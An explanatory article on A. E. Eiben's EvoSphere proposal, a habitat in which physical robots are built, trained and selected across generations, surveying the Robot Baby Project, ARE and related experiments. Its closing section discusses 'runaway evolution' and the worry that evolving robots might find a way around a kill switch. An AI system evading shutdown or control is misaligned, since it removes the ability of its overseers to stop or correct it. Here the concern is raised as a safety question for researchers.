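# EvoSphere: Gusz Eiben's proposal for a world in which physical robots evolve

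## What is an EvoSphere, and why did Eiben propose it?

EvoSphere is a proposed habitat for physical robots that evolve. A factory in the habitat would build each new robot from an inherited code, the robot would learn to control its body, and robots that did well would pass parts of their code to the next generation. The computer scientist A. E. (Gusz) Eiben of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam proposed it in 2015 in a lecture and a chapter, both titled *EvoSphere: The World of Robot Evolution*. The lecture opened a conference on natural computing on December 15, 2015 (IRDTA, *TPNC 2015 Program*, 2015).

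Before turning to robots, Eiben worked in software and co-wrote a textbook on evolutionary computing, a branch of computer science whose search methods are based on Darwinian evolution. He wanted to apply those methods to machines with bodies in order to create intelligence. Twentieth-century AI was mostly about thinking, for chess or medical diagnosis, but according to Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), the challenge now is to make machines that act in a physical environment. Eiben's premise, as the interviewer Emil Rijcken reports it, is that if evolution can create intelligence, artificial evolution can create artificial intelligence. Eiben acknowledges that this might take too long. In *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021), a review of whether the idea can work at all, he points out that sophisticated life took billions of years to appear, and he leaves open whether a robot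 population would need weeks, years or millennia to produce anything good.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by generating many and keeping the better ones. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, a 2015 Nature article by Eiben and Smith, describes the steps. The programmer chooses a representation, which is a data format that can describe any candidate solution, and a fitness measure, which scores how well a candidate solves the problem. The program creates a starting population, scores it, and picks parents with a bias towards high scores. It makes offspring through mutation, which randomly changes some values in one parent's data, and recombination, which mixes values from two or more parents. It then selects which parents and offspring to keep, and repeats the cycle.

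This process relies on inheritance, which helps only if similar individuals have roughly similar fitness. Otherwise, selecting good parents would be no better than generating new designs at random. The process also doesn't guarantee the best possible design. Eiben and Smith call evolutionary algorithms "approximizers", useful when a good answer is enough and nobody knows the optimum.

The genotype is the data that the program mutates and recombines. The phenotype is the thing that data describes, and it gets the score. A robot's phenotype is the physical machine, which consists of a body and a controller, the software that drives the body. Its genotype is the code from which a factory could build the robot. In Eiben's 2021 scheme, one segment of the code specifies the body and another the controller, and each can have its own rules for mutation and recombination. Two robots therefore "mate"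 only in the sense that a computer mixes their codes. Somebody or something must then construct the child, which takes far more work in a workshop than in software.

The standard example of the method's success is an antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. An evolutionary algorithm designed it, and Eiben and Smith describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The algorithm generated and tested thousands of designs, many with odd structures that an expert would probably never have drawn, and it could adjust them quickly when the requirements changed.

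### The reality gap

Robots are harder to score than antennas. A robot's code determines its body and controller, but its score depends on its behaviour, which is also affected by the floor, the light and other objects in the room. *In Vivo Veritas* (Eiben, 2014) adds behaviour to the usual chain of genotype – phenotype – fitness, so the chain for robots is genotype – phenotype – behaviour – fitness. This extra link makes the scores noisy and slow to obtain, because a controller has to run for a while under different conditions before anyone can tell how good it is.

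Researchers therefore did most of the scoring in simulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in Robohub's *robot bodies and how to evolve them* in January 2015 that every project he knew of on real robot bodies ran the whole evolutionary process in simulation, and the researchers built only the fittest robot at the end.

That last step is difficult because of the reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how its physical copy behaves. According to SIGEVOlution, a newsletter on evolutionary computation, some difference remains however accurate the simulator is. Selection can also make the problem worse. If the simulator gets friction slightly wrong, a design that benefits from the error will score as well as one that can really walk, and over many generations the population may fill up with designs that rely on the error.

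The gap matters for science as well as for engineering, and Eiben gives an example from his own work. In 2005 he and three colleagues simulated a society of agents whose bodies differed in features such as speed and strength, and whose minds differed in their preferences. In one version both bodies and minds evolved, while in the other only the bodies evolved and the minds learned during the agents' lives. The two populations ended up with completely different bodies in the same environment. This would be a striking result about how minds shape bodies if it held outside the simulation, but the model was so simple that Eiben could not say that it did. An experiment with real robots might even find the opposite.

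If every robot in the population is physical, evolution doesn't rely on a simulator that may be inaccurate. In the abstract of the 2015 chapter, Eiben calls real hardware a pivotal feature for this reason and adds that it guarantees physically feasible solutions.

The guarantee holds only for the environment in which a robot was tested. Eiben's favourite application is monitoring a rainforest, where no engineer knows in advance whether legs or wheels would be better, or whether the robot should slip through gaps in the vegetation or crush what stands in its way. One plan in his 2021 paper is to evolve robots in a mock-up of the forest, such as a garden, and then manufacture many copies of the winner for use in the real one. The physics in a garden is real, but the mud, slopes or rain may differ from those in the forest. Evolving robots in hardware removes the gap between software and the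 physical world, but a gap remains between the place where the robots evolve and the place where they work. To remove both, the robots would have to evolve in the forest while they work.

### The Evolution of Things

Eiben's name for evolution that acts on physical objects is the Evolution of Things. Engineers had used evolutionary algorithms on physical designs for decades, including a well-known nozzle by Schwefel, but they made the object only after the algorithm had finished. The preprint *Evolution of Things* (2011) proposes to "liberate" evolution from the computer, so that the process itself takes place among tangible objects. A year later Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, gave the idea a definition. A system qualifies if it has these properties:

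1. It consists of physical units, instead of virtual individuals in a computer.
2. It has real birth and death. Reproduction creates new physical objects, and survivor selection effectively eliminates them.
3. The environment drives selection, either alone or together with a score that users set for some task.
4. Reproduction and survivor selection are not coupled in a central loop. The individuals "decide" for themselves when and with whom to mate.

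The concept applies beyond robots. The three authors also include a population of engineered bacteria. Bacteria already reproduce, so the designer only has to arrange the selection. With robots, engineers can program the controllers and specify the parts, but reproduction is the hard part.

Decentralised mating differs from the other items in the list because, as the authors concede, a system could be embodied without it. They include it because nature works that way. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps its population constant by removing one individual for each one it adds. If births and deaths come from separate local decisions, nothing keeps the population constant, and Eiben warned in 2014 that it can die out or grow until the process halts. In one simulation he cites, agents could learn how readily to mate. Producing offspring used energy and brought the parent no benefit, so the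 agents learned to stop mating, and the population went extinct. The researchers fixed this with a built-in reward for mating, though they did not know how large the reward should be.

The definition also separated the new idea from an older one with almost the same name. Watson, Ficici and Pollack had used "embodied evolution" for a group of physical robots that evolve their controllers while their bodies stay the same. Eiben and colleagues suggested calling such systems weakly embodied, and keeping "strongly embodied" for systems in which the evolving objects are themselves physical. Eiben used both terms again in 2014 and equated strongly embodied evolution with the Evolution of Things.

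Weakly and strongly embodied evolution can go wrong in different ways. In weakly embodied evolution, only software reproduces, so an experimenter who starts with twenty robots may lose some, for example when a bad controller drives one off a table, but never gains any. In strongly embodied evolution, every new genotype requires a new robot, so the population can grow, and later robots may have bodies that nobody designed. When Eiben surveyed the field in 2014, he found no one who had yet evolved bodies and controllers together in the real world while the robots were operating. He proposed EvoSphere as a way to do this.

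### What the facility was for

Some of the aims in the 2015 abstract are practical. Eiben expected an EvoSphere to yield robots that are hard to obtain with traditional design and optimisation, and original solutions that a human designer would be unlikely to think of. The antenna makes this somewhat believable, but it came from a digital process that could easily try thousands of candidates, and the chance of finding a surprising design depends partly on how many are tried. A facility that has to manufacture each candidate will try far fewer, so the antenna doesn't show whether physical evolution would still produce original designs at that scale.

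The other aim was scientific, to create an evolving ecosystem in which to study evolution and embodied intelligence. Biologists have only life on Earth to study, and in 1992 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith remarked, in a line Eiben and Smith quote, that "we cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide us with a second" evolving system. Robots could be that second system. They share no chemistry with living things, so a pattern found in both would be a better candidate for a general law of evolution than one found only in carbon-based life. Experimenters can also rerun a robot population from the same start, or change one rule of inheritance and observe the effect. The scientific aim seems the stronger half of the proposal, since researchers can learn something about evolution from an experiment even if the robots turn out to be useless.

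Eiben had pitched the project in these terms to colleagues in Amsterdam on January 19, 2015 (the date is from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's list of his talks). The talk's abstract, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *EvoSphere*, compares the facility to CERN, the European particle physics lab, because it would be complex, expensive, and open to researchers from different disciplines, who would take turns using it or, better, run joint experiments. It would need elaborate equipment to monitor and log the population, including video and intercepted messages between robots. The team would stream live video on the internet, partly for publicity, and seek a public discussion of the ethical and philosophical issues. Eiben hoped to pay for the facility with a grant from NWO, the Dutch research council, backed by groups from the city's two universities. Seven years later, he still thought of it as an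 instrument. A slide in Eiben (2022), in *Evoling Embodied Intelligence*, pairs stars with the telescope, particles with the cyclotron, and evolution with the EvoSphere.

Eiben ends the 2015 abstract by writing that, in the long term, the technology could lead to robot populations that evolve "in the wild" and adapt to unforeseen and changing circumstances. In 2014 he had already named some candidate places: extremely deep mines, the deep sea, other planets and the inside of the human body. His talk abstract *Evolving Robot Software and Hardware* distinguishes two scenarios. On a "breeding farm", people steer selection until a good design emerges, and then evolution stops. On "another planet", the population adapts without direct human oversight, and evolution never stops. Eiben told Rijcken that EvoSphere is a generic concept and that the breeding farm is only one subtype.

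### Where the EvoSphere ends

In Eiben's 2021 restatement, an EvoSphere consists of a Robot Fabricator, which makes the robots, a Training Facility, where they learn, and an Arena that "represents the outside world where the mature robots need to operate". This definition doesn't include walls, though the name and the comparison with CERN both suggest an enclosure. It is also hard to imagine cameras following every robot and receivers picking up every message in a space without walls.

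"Represents" could mean that the Arena is a stand-in for the outside world, and later in the same paper Eiben does mention a test ground that serves as the Arena. It could also mean that "Arena" is a diagram label for wherever the adult robots are. Research Outreach's *EvoSphere* (2022), a feature produced with Eiben's cooperation, calls the last stage of a robot's life "the real world". The Arena could be a fenced garden on a breeding farm, while for robots on Mars it would be the planet itself.

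In 2012, Eiben and colleagues wrote that experimenters could reduce the risk of uncontrolled population growth by working in sealed environments, as laboratories do with dangerous germs. They recognized that this would rule out some of the applications they most wanted, such as robot companions and medical nano-robots, which have to move freely among people or inside them. For those cases, they called for a way to shut the system down.

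Eiben's firm requirement is that all robots be built in one Robot Fabricator, or a small number of them, that people can switch off. He rejects any robotic equivalent of eggs, pregnancy or cell division. This requirement is compatible with a definition under which individuals decide for themselves when and with whom to mate, if choosing a partner and building the child are separate events. Robots may pick partners anywhere, but the combined genotype has to go to the Fabricator before it becomes a machine. The process is still evolution because it includes variation, inheritance and selection.

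Even this boundary surrounds a machine that can be moved. For a mission to make another planet habitable, Eiben imagines a production facility on the planet, with a 3D printer that turns local soil and atmospheric gases into new robots. The robots would be free to roam and could reach the factory, while the people with a reason to switch it off would be on Earth.

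## How would robots be built, trained and selected in an EvoSphere?

The plan for a robot's life in an EvoSphere comes from *The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013), published two years before the EvoSphere chapter. The plan is a triangle whose corners are events. At conception, a new genotype becomes active and construction starts. At delivery, the body is complete. At fertility, the robot may have offspring, and the conception of a child starts a new triangle. The sides are the stages between these events, and an EvoSphere has one component for each: the Robot Fabricator for building, the Training Facility for infancy and the Arena for mature life.

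The cycle runs from a robot's conception to the conception of its own child, rather than to the robot's death. A parent can stay in the population alongside its child and have several children before it breaks down.

### From genotype to body

In the version that the Amsterdam group is developing, an adult robot that meets the researchers' conditions sends its genotype to the Fabricator. According to Open Access Government, a computer there combines this genotype with another robot's. The result is a file, and most of the expense comes after this step, so Eiben wants software to screen the file before any machine starts work.

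Eiben describes two filters that he and colleagues introduced in 2020. Manufacturability is whether the particular Fabricator being used can build the body. A plan fails if two parts would occupy the same space, if it has an overhang that the printer can't produce, or if the robot arms can't get a component into position. Viability is whether the finished robot could operate at all. For example, a robot without a battery or motors could not. Natural evolution has no such check and produces huge numbers of organisms that die before they reproduce, but a robot population is too small and too expensive to sustain such losses.

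The filters also limit what evolution can find. A population reaches an unusual design through a chain of ancestors, and if the Fabricator can't build one of them, the population can't reach the design that way, even if the design itself would be easy to make. Eiben leaves open how large this effect would be. Because of it, the robots would adapt partly to the factory, and two EvoSpheres with different printers might produce different robots for the same forest.

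If the genotype passes, 3D printers make the structural parts, and robot arms attach ready-made components such as processors, servo motors and cameras. These come from a stock that Eiben calls an "organ bank", which is needed because no printer can yet produce a good motor or circuit board.

The 2013 paper allows two kinds of genotype. One is a blueprint that specifies the body's shape, so construction ends when the body matches it. The other is a set of growth rules, which let the shape also depend on chance and on conditions during construction. Growth rules are closer to biology, but they would presumably make screening harder, since the software would have to predict a body that the genotype doesn't fully determine.

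### Learning to use the body

A newborn robot may be unable to control its body. Its parents could reproduce because their bodies and controllers worked well together, but recombination and mutation can give a child a body and controller that don't match. For example, it might inherit legs from one parent and a controller suited to wheels from the other. Even a controller that fits the body is probably not the best of the vast number that could run it.

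The robot gets a better controller in the Training Facility. In the Amsterdam design, external computers generate a controller and try it on the robot while overhead cameras record how well it does. The computers then use the score to generate the next controller. The robot learns skills that depend on its body, such as walking, avoiding obstacles, crossing rough ground and grabbing objects. Engineers can install image processing or wireless communication on every robot without training, because those work the same way in any body.

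Eiben doesn't prescribe a learning method, so the robots could use reinforcement learning or any other procedure that can search through possible controllers. The method has to work on bodies that nobody has seen before, which is difficult because researchers who train robots usually know the body in advance and tune their method to it.

The learning could also use an evolutionary algorithm, with one evolutionary loop running inside another. The inner loop varies and selects controllers for a single robot while its body stays the same. The outer loop varies and selects whole robots. It can select a robot only after the inner loop finishes, because the robot gets its fitness score at the end of infancy.

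That score comes from a final test. A robot that passes becomes a fertile adult and enters the Arena. Research Outreach notes that one that fails leaves the system, and the researchers can recycle its body. The 2013 paper left the criterion open. It could be a minimum speed, an amount of energy collected, a low number of collisions or a certain age. A minimum age would let nearly every robot that keeps running become a parent, whereas a speed test would remove slow robots before they could show any other abilities.

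The test is meant to keep the genes of poor robots out of the population. In 2017, Cheney and colleagues published a method that instead protects new robots. A new robot can reproduce right away, and for a while the algorithm cannot remove it, which gives its controller time to catch up with those of established rivals. Eiben's rule saves resources, but Cheney's seems better at preserving unusual bodies that take a long time to learn to control, and these may be the ones that an EvoSphere is supposed to discover. Eiben wrote in 2021 that a comparison of the two was under way.

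A robot's children do not automatically inherit what it learns. In the basic scheme, they inherit code from the controller their parent was built with. Designers could instead write the learned controller back into the genotype, an arrangement called Lamarckian after the biologist who thought animals inherit acquired traits. Eiben calls the simulation results of this approach very promising. Even without it, learning can influence evolution, because robots whose bodies make learning easier score better. He cites simulations in which bodies became better suited to learning over the generations.

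### What a robot costs in time

For Eiben, infancy is optional in a simulator but necessary in hardware, and he supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose that the Fabricator needs 12 hours to build a robot, that a computer needs 10 seconds to produce and install a new controller, and that one test takes a minute. Then:

- 1,000 new robots, each tested once, take 1,000 × (12 hours + 1 minute), or about 501 days.
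- 1,000 new controllers, tested in a robot that already exists, take 1,000 × 70 seconds, or about 19 hours.

A new body therefore takes roughly 600 times as long as a new controller, so it makes sense to find out what each body can do before building another.

The figures are guesses, and the comparison leaves out that every robot in an EvoSphere has to learn, so the 19 hours of training come on top of the 12 hours of building. If each infant tried 1,000 controllers and the Training Facility had room for only one infant, training would be the bottleneck, and 1,000 robots would need about 810 days. With room for two, building would again be the bottleneck, and 1,000 robots would still take well over a year.

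Eiben also suggests saving time by evolving a simulated population alongside the real one and treating the two as a single species. Both would use the same genetic code, so a physical robot could have a virtual parent, and the Fabricator could build a promising virtual robot from its genotype. The simulator would test many designs quickly, and genes that had done well in physical robots would be passed back to the simulated population. Using simulation brings back some of the reality gap that EvoSphere was meant to remove, although results from the physical trials could be used to correct the simulator.

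### Who becomes a parent

An adult robot in the Arena has to keep working in its environment, and people also want it to do something useful. In 2013, Eiben and colleagues relied almost entirely on the environment for selection. A robot was fit if it survived to maturity and managed to mate, so there was no need to calculate its fitness with a formula. By 2021, Eiben had given usefulness a larger role. The environment would still remove robots that couldn't cope, but designers could program the rest with a "basic instinct" to choose partners that perform well at their task.

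The two demands can conflict. A robot has to collect samples to be useful, but it may run down its battery if it never stops. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested MONEE (Multi-Objective aNd open-Ended Evolution), a method for combining the two demands. The environment determines which robots spread their genotypes, and task performance determines which of those genotypes produce offspring.

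In one simulation, 100 small wheeled robots moved around an arena with obstacles and 300 pucks, half green and half red. The robots had identical bodies, and only their controllers evolved. Each controller ran for 2,000 time steps, during which the robot broadcast its genotype and the number of pucks it had collected over a short distance. The robot then stood still for 200 steps and received genotypes from others that came near. It chose one, with a bias towards high puck counts, mutated it and started again with the new controller. A robot that hardly moved met few receivers and left few descendants, however many pucks it had.

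Over 64 runs, the robots learned to collect far more pucks than in a control experiment where the receiver chose a genotype at random. They were about as good at spreading their genotypes as the control robots, so the task did not reduce their viability. But this was an easy case, because a robot that drives around a lot meets more receivers and runs over more pucks, so the two selection pressures mostly favoured the same behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the useful behaviour were dangerous.

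MONEE also has a market mechanism for populations with several tasks, which makes pucks worth more when fewer robots collect their colour. It made no significant difference until Haasdijk and colleagues slowed down robots that collected both colours, to as little as half speed for an even mix. Most populations then collected almost only one colour without the market, but roughly equal amounts of both with it. The amounts were no longer balanced when the researchers made the pressure to specialise very strong.

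People can also choose the parents themselves. Eiben sorts evolving robot systems into four types, according to whether people take part in selection and in reproduction:

| | People help select | Selection without people |
|---|---|---|
| **People help build** | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| **Automatic building** | Type 3 | Type 4 |

The breeding farm can be a Type 1 system, and the unattended colony on another planet is Type 4. In the workshop, people can finish assembly work that robot arms can't do, and during selection they may recognise a good robot without being able to put their preference into a formula. But according to Research Outreach, they have to repeat the whole breeding process when the task or the environment changes. A population that selects its own parents avoids this, but it improves more slowly.

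### Keeping the population alive

Eiben drew his warning from simulations, which show how easily a population without central management can explode or die out.

In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008), Griffioen, Smit and Eiben ran the simulation in which agents learned to stop mating. They placed 500 agents on a grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. An agent had to be 1,000 time steps old to mate, and each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. With evolution alone, the population died out after about 1,000 steps, around the time when agents could first mate. The researchers then let the agents learn during their lives, with energy gained or lost as the reward. The population lasted longer, but mating usually used more energy than anything else an agent could do. The agents came to mate about once every 3,000 steps, although their average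 age was only 1,000 steps, and by step 15,000 hardly any were left.

The built-in reward for mating saved the population even when it was set to zero, because most other actions used energy and so were less rewarding. An EvoSphere may already be close to this condition, because a robot parent only has to send a file and the Fabricator supplies the energy and materials for the child. The robot would therefore have much less reason to unlearn mating, though finding a partner might still take time and battery power.

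The same experiment gives a reason for caution about learning. Many of the surviving agents had learned to save energy by doing nothing for much of the time, rather than learning which plants were safe. In a milder world, where evolution could sustain the population without learning, agents that could also learn were slower to get good at choosing plants, because learning kept poorly adapted agents alive. Griffioen and colleagues call this a hiding effect. A Training Facility could produce it too, if good training let robots with poor genotypes pass the final test.

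A different remedy is to let individuals regulate their own chances of reproducing and surviving according to the state of the whole population. In *Peer-to-peer evolutionary algorithms with adaptive autonomous selection* (Wickramasinghe, van Steen and Eiben, 2007), individuals exchanged messages to estimate the population's size and fitness, then used the estimates to adjust those chances. This kept the population size stable without a central manager. However, the individuals were candidate solutions to a test problem, not robots that could be out of radio range or take 12 hours to build.

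Simulations with more realistic robots used cruder methods. In *Revolve*, Hupkes, Jelisavcic and Eiben (2018) simulated robots on one shared open plain. A robot was born every 15 seconds, and those that scored well below the average for locomotion died. To prevent extinction, the program kept the population at 8 or more. If the population reached 30 and no robot was bad enough to die, the program killed the least fit 70 percent. So the population remained stable because the experimenters had set a minimum and a maximum. Griffioen and colleagues also limited their population, by preventing agents from reproducing while there were more than about 2,000.

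In a physical EvoSphere, a single Fabricator would limit the size of the population. Populations could explode in the simulations because more parents could produce more children, but a Fabricator that needs 12 hours per robot can make only two a day, however many robots mate. If adults lasted 30 days on average, the population could not stay above about 60, and if half of the infants failed their test, it could not stay above 30. The population could still die out if, for a month, robots broke down faster than usual or most infants failed, unless people built more.

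## How much of an EvoSphere has been built?

No one appears to have built a complete EvoSphere. Separate projects have produced an automatic robot factory, robots that learned to walk from camera feedback, and a pen in which two robots exchanged genotypes. No project has combined all of these and kept them running for many generations. The longest hardware run among these projects lasted ten generations, and its robots could neither sense nor learn.

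### The mother robot

That run dates from 2015, the same year as the EvoSphere proposal. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, by Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, describes a robot arm in Zurich and Cambridge, the "mother robot", that builds small robots out of cubes. Some cubes are plain wood, and others contain a motor that swings one face back and forth. The arm picks up a cube, turns it and hot-glues it on top of the structure. The genotype is a list of these building steps. Each of its one to five genes adds one cube and, if the cube has a motor, sets how far and when the face swings.

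The arm then carried the robot to a test area, where the robot ran for four or eight seconds while an overhead camera measured how far it got. Its fitness was its speed. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm on a desktop computer then produced the next generation of genotypes. The researchers ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, for a total of 500 robots. About 96 percent of the builds succeeded, and a failed build scored zero.

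Fitness rose by more than 40 percent in every experiment. On soft foam, the average speed of the best three robots went from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second. Two other experiments got stuck on very simple bodies, at 2.9 centimetres per second. Each experiment had different settings and ran only once, so the differences between them could partly be luck.

The results also bear on the question of how much a factory limits what evolution can find, which Eiben left open. The arm could not lift more than 550 grams, so a robot could have at most three motor cubes. The arm could only add cubes on top, and the half-built robot had to stand by itself. Software therefore rejected genotypes the arm could not build or that would not work. It rejected about 19 percent of the mutants of one-gene genotypes but 55 percent of the mutants of three-gene genotypes, so the factory restricted the more complex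 robots most.

In the first four experiments, one type of body took over the population. For the fifth, the researchers dropped the stability rule and steadied wobbly robots by hand during construction. The bodies became more varied, and the top speed reached 7.2 centimetres per second. Brodbeck and colleagues credit the relaxed rule, but they also started the fifth experiment with good designs from earlier ones and made large mutations more common. Their calculation with 1.25 million random genotypes is better evidence, because they changed only the building rules, and the range of possible bodies widened as they removed them.

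People still had to take every robot apart after its test and clean off the glue. In EvoSphere terms, the system was a Robot Fabricator with a test bench. It had no Training Facility, because the robots did not learn, and no Arena, because each robot was tested alone.

### The Robot Baby Project

Eiben's group instead set out to build the whole life cycle, with each step as simple as possible. In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues (2017) began with two hand-designed parents, a blue robot called the Spider and a green one called the Gecko. Both consisted of plastic bricks and motorised hinges around a core that held a small computer. The colours only showed which parent each part of the child came from.

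A carpeted pen of 2.2 by 3.0 metres with a wooden border served as both Training Facility and Arena. The robots started with random controllers. A camera above the pen tracked a marker on each robot's back, a server turned the track into a score, and a learning program on the robot used the score to adjust the robot's movements. After 30 attempts, which took 20 to 30 minutes, the robots could cross the pen. They learned much less well than their simulated versions, partly because an average of 1.5 motors broke per training run.

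A red light in one corner served as the fertility test. A robot that got close enough to it counted as an adult and began to broadcast mating requests. Once both robots had reached the light and answered each other, they sent their genotypes to a server. Each genotype is a tree, with the core as its root and the other parts as branches. The server swapped random branches between the two trees and applied mutation. The child had a white core, twelve green parts and three blue ones, so most of its body plan came from Gecko.

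People did all the construction, which took about a day per robot. They printed the parts, screwed in the motors, threaded the cables through the body and installed the software. They also swapped the batteries between training runs. The learning, the exchange of requests and the mixing of genotypes were automatic. Jelisavcic and colleagues argue that the manual work reflects the available technology and money and does not invalidate the concept. This seems right for reproduction, because the child inherits the same body plan whether a person or a robot arm assembles it.

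For robots to evolve, inherited differences must affect which of them reproduce, generation after generation. The Spider and the Gecko had no choice of mate, because each accepted any partner and only one was available. The cycle also ended when the child was assembled, before it was trained or had offspring. The researchers therefore claimed only one reproduction cycle, "the basic unit to be repeated for evolution".

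They also estimated that if they repeated it with parts printed in advance, they could assemble at least six robots a day and reach 100 in a month. No more than 40 would exist at once, and at two square metres each they would need an arena of about 80 square metres. In the group's simulations, 100 births were enough for a population to become clearly better at moving around, so a month of production might have shown some evolution. But if the motors kept breaking at the same rate, one training run for each of 100 infants would destroy about 150 motors.

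Building robots by hand had already proved slow when Long and colleagues evolved the backbones of swimming robot fish. According to Jelisavcic and colleagues, each new generation took weeks to build, and Long's team managed only a few experiments of a few generations each.

### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

The next project tried to automate construction. Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) began in 2018 with a four-year grant from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and physical sciences, which Rijcken puts at two million euros. The partners were the University of York, Edinburgh Napier University, the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Eiben's university in Amsterdam. Winfield, who led the Bristol part, wrote in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018) that the team had sought funding for about five years.

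The team wanted its robots to clean up nuclear plants, so it planned to test them in a mock plant. It also planned to combine the whole life cycle in one working demonstrator.

The Robot Fabricator, called RoboFab, was more ambitious than the mother robot because it did not rely on standard cubes. A 3D printer made a plastic skeleton of almost any shape. A robot arm then attached a small computer and whatever sensors, wheels and joints the genotype specified, and wired them up (Hart, 2022, *Towards the Autonomous Evolution of Robot Ecosystems*). Winfield had originally planned to put the components in place first and print the plastic over them. RoboFab had no feedback during assembly, so it could make a mistake and carry on. In July 2021, Eiben knew of only two working Robot Fabricators, this one and the mother robot.

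ARE also addressed the problem of newborn robots whose controllers do not fit their bodies. The team kept a library of good controllers, sorted by how many wheels, joints and sensors of each type a robot had. A new robot could start learning from a stored controller for its type, even one from an unrelated robot. Hart reports that this made learning considerably faster. The match was rough, though, because the sorting did not account for the shape of the skeleton or the position of the parts.

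The plan was to put into practice Eiben's idea that simulated and physical robots can interbreed as one species. A program called the Ecosystem Manager would move genotypes between the simulator and the real world. According to the University of York, people could direct it by hand or let it run on its own. A central program ran the selection, possibly with a human breeder, whereas the robots in the Robot Baby Project had arranged their own mating.

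Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, describe the version that the team eventually ran. One round worked as follows:

1. Ten separate populations evolved in simulation and produced 50 designs each.
2. From these 500 designs, the program picked five that performed well and had unusual bodies. The team had these built as real robots.
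3. Each real robot went through 100 trials. It used its simulated twin's controller for the first ten and random variations on that controller for the next 80. The last ten repeated the best variation, and their average was the robot's fitness.
4. The program ranked the five robots by fitness and by how varied their mutants would be. Mutated copies of the top four then started the next ten simulated populations. The best robot supplied four populations, and the others three, two and one.

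The experiment had four simulated stages and four physical ones, which at full size amount to 2,000 simulated designs and 20 real robots. The physical tests affected evolution because they determined which designs had descendants in the next round. But each new population came from a single real robot, so the planned mating between a virtual and a physical parent did not take place. The four batches of real robots are not successive generations, since simulated evolution took place between them.

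The trials in step 3 were necessary because the reality gap differs from body to body. Buchanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots that dragged themselves along differed more from their simulations than robots that walked. Correcting the simulator for one robot may therefore not help with the next. The trials also gave each robot a simple form of infancy, though the learning consisted only of picking the best of 80 random variations.

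The test environment was a square arena about two metres wide, with barriers and an uneven floor, and was much simpler than a nuclear plant. Eiben had expected the project to fall short of its clean-up goal. He told Rijcken that "we will not make it", as is typical of such visionary projects, but that the team had learned a lot and would know how to make it work with another four years of funding.

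### Eiben's forecasts and the state of the field in 2026

In 2021, Eiben knew of no working Training Facility. The Robot Baby Project had trained robots in a pen with camera feedback four years earlier, so he presumably meant a dedicated facility. He expected Fabricators and Training Facilities to be joined to a test ground within five to ten years, between July 2026 and July 2031.

In April 2022, Research Outreach asked Eiben how close a practical EvoSphere was, and he first answered "about €2M away". He then estimated that a version in which people finish the assembly would take two to four years, and a fully hands-free one five to ten. The period for the first estimate ended in April 2026, apparently without such a facility in operation. It is too early to judge the second, which covers April 2027 to April 2032.

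In December 2022, Open Access Government described Eiben's group in Amsterdam as working on "the first prototype of an evosphere". The article is a commercial profile and doesn't give the number of robots or generations. It is evidence that the group was assembling the components, but not that a population of robots had evolved in them.

Eiben's forecasts depended on funding, so the missed date does not show that the idea is unworkable. His cost estimate looks low, though, because ARE had a grant of about that size and produced a Fabricator and a four-stage experiment, but not a complete habitat. Having people assemble the robots would save the cost of automating the factory, but they would have to build robots every day.

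The three main projects each have something that the others lack:

| | Construction | Learning in hardware | Shared arena | Generations in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mother robot** | Robot arm | None | No | Ten in each of five experiments |
| **Robot Baby Project** | By hand | Walking, with camera feedback | Yes | Two parents and one child |
| **ARE** | 3D printer and robot arm | 80 trial controllers per robot | No | Four batches of five, with simulated evolution in between |

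By 2024, Buchanan and colleagues had described a third automatic builder, a robot arm that joins modules with magnets and uses a camera to correct its own positioning errors, which RoboFab could not do. Automatic construction is therefore the best developed of the three components, and a large population that lives together, chooses mates and replaces itself is the least developed.

Meanwhile, much of the field has continued to evolve robots in simulation and build only the best designs. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved robot hands with up to five fingers and 25 joints, far more complex than anything the mother robot could build. Their best design for turning objects had two working fingers. It turned them at 3.66 radians per second in simulation and 1.39 in reality, with objects that were new to it. The real-world speed was still almost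 twice that of the best earlier evolved hand.

Guo and colleagues consider simulation necessary, because evolution without it is "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots". They cite the mother robot for this, which suggests that evolution purely in hardware has not moved far beyond it in eleven years. An engineer who needs a good gripper may accept a design that is somewhat slower once built than it was in simulation. Simulation suits Eiben's scientific aim less well, because a simulated population cannot serve as a second, physical example of evolution.

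## Would central reproduction keep evolving robots under control?

Central reproduction would limit how many robots exist and let people stop making new ones, but it would give them much less control over robots that have already left the factory.

### How Eiben arrived at the rule

In 2012, Eiben and colleagues used the term "runaway evolution" for a population that grows without control and may develop unwanted features. They proposed a "kill switch" to shut the system down but left its design open. Synthetic biologists were already working on kill switches, such as suicide genes, for engineered organisms. Eiben and colleagues worried that evolution, which often finds solutions its designers didn't think of, might find a way around the switch. They called this the "Jurassic Park problem", after the story in which scientists create only female dinosaurs to prevent breeding and the animals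 breed anyway.

A year later, the Triangle of Life paper still allowed several kinds of reproduction. Eiben and colleagues listed three for robots whose bodies consist of small modules:

- In a birth clinic, a central facility receives the child's genotype and builds the child from spare modules.
- In self-sacrifice, one parent takes itself apart and its modules form the child.
- With eggs, a stationary module collects genotypes from other robots, combines two of them, and recruits free modules to form the child.

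Weel and colleagues had tested the egg system in a simple simulator, but its modules existed as physical robots. SYMBRION, a European project that ran from 2008 to 2013, had built small robots that could find each other by infrared signals and dock to form a larger body without a factory.

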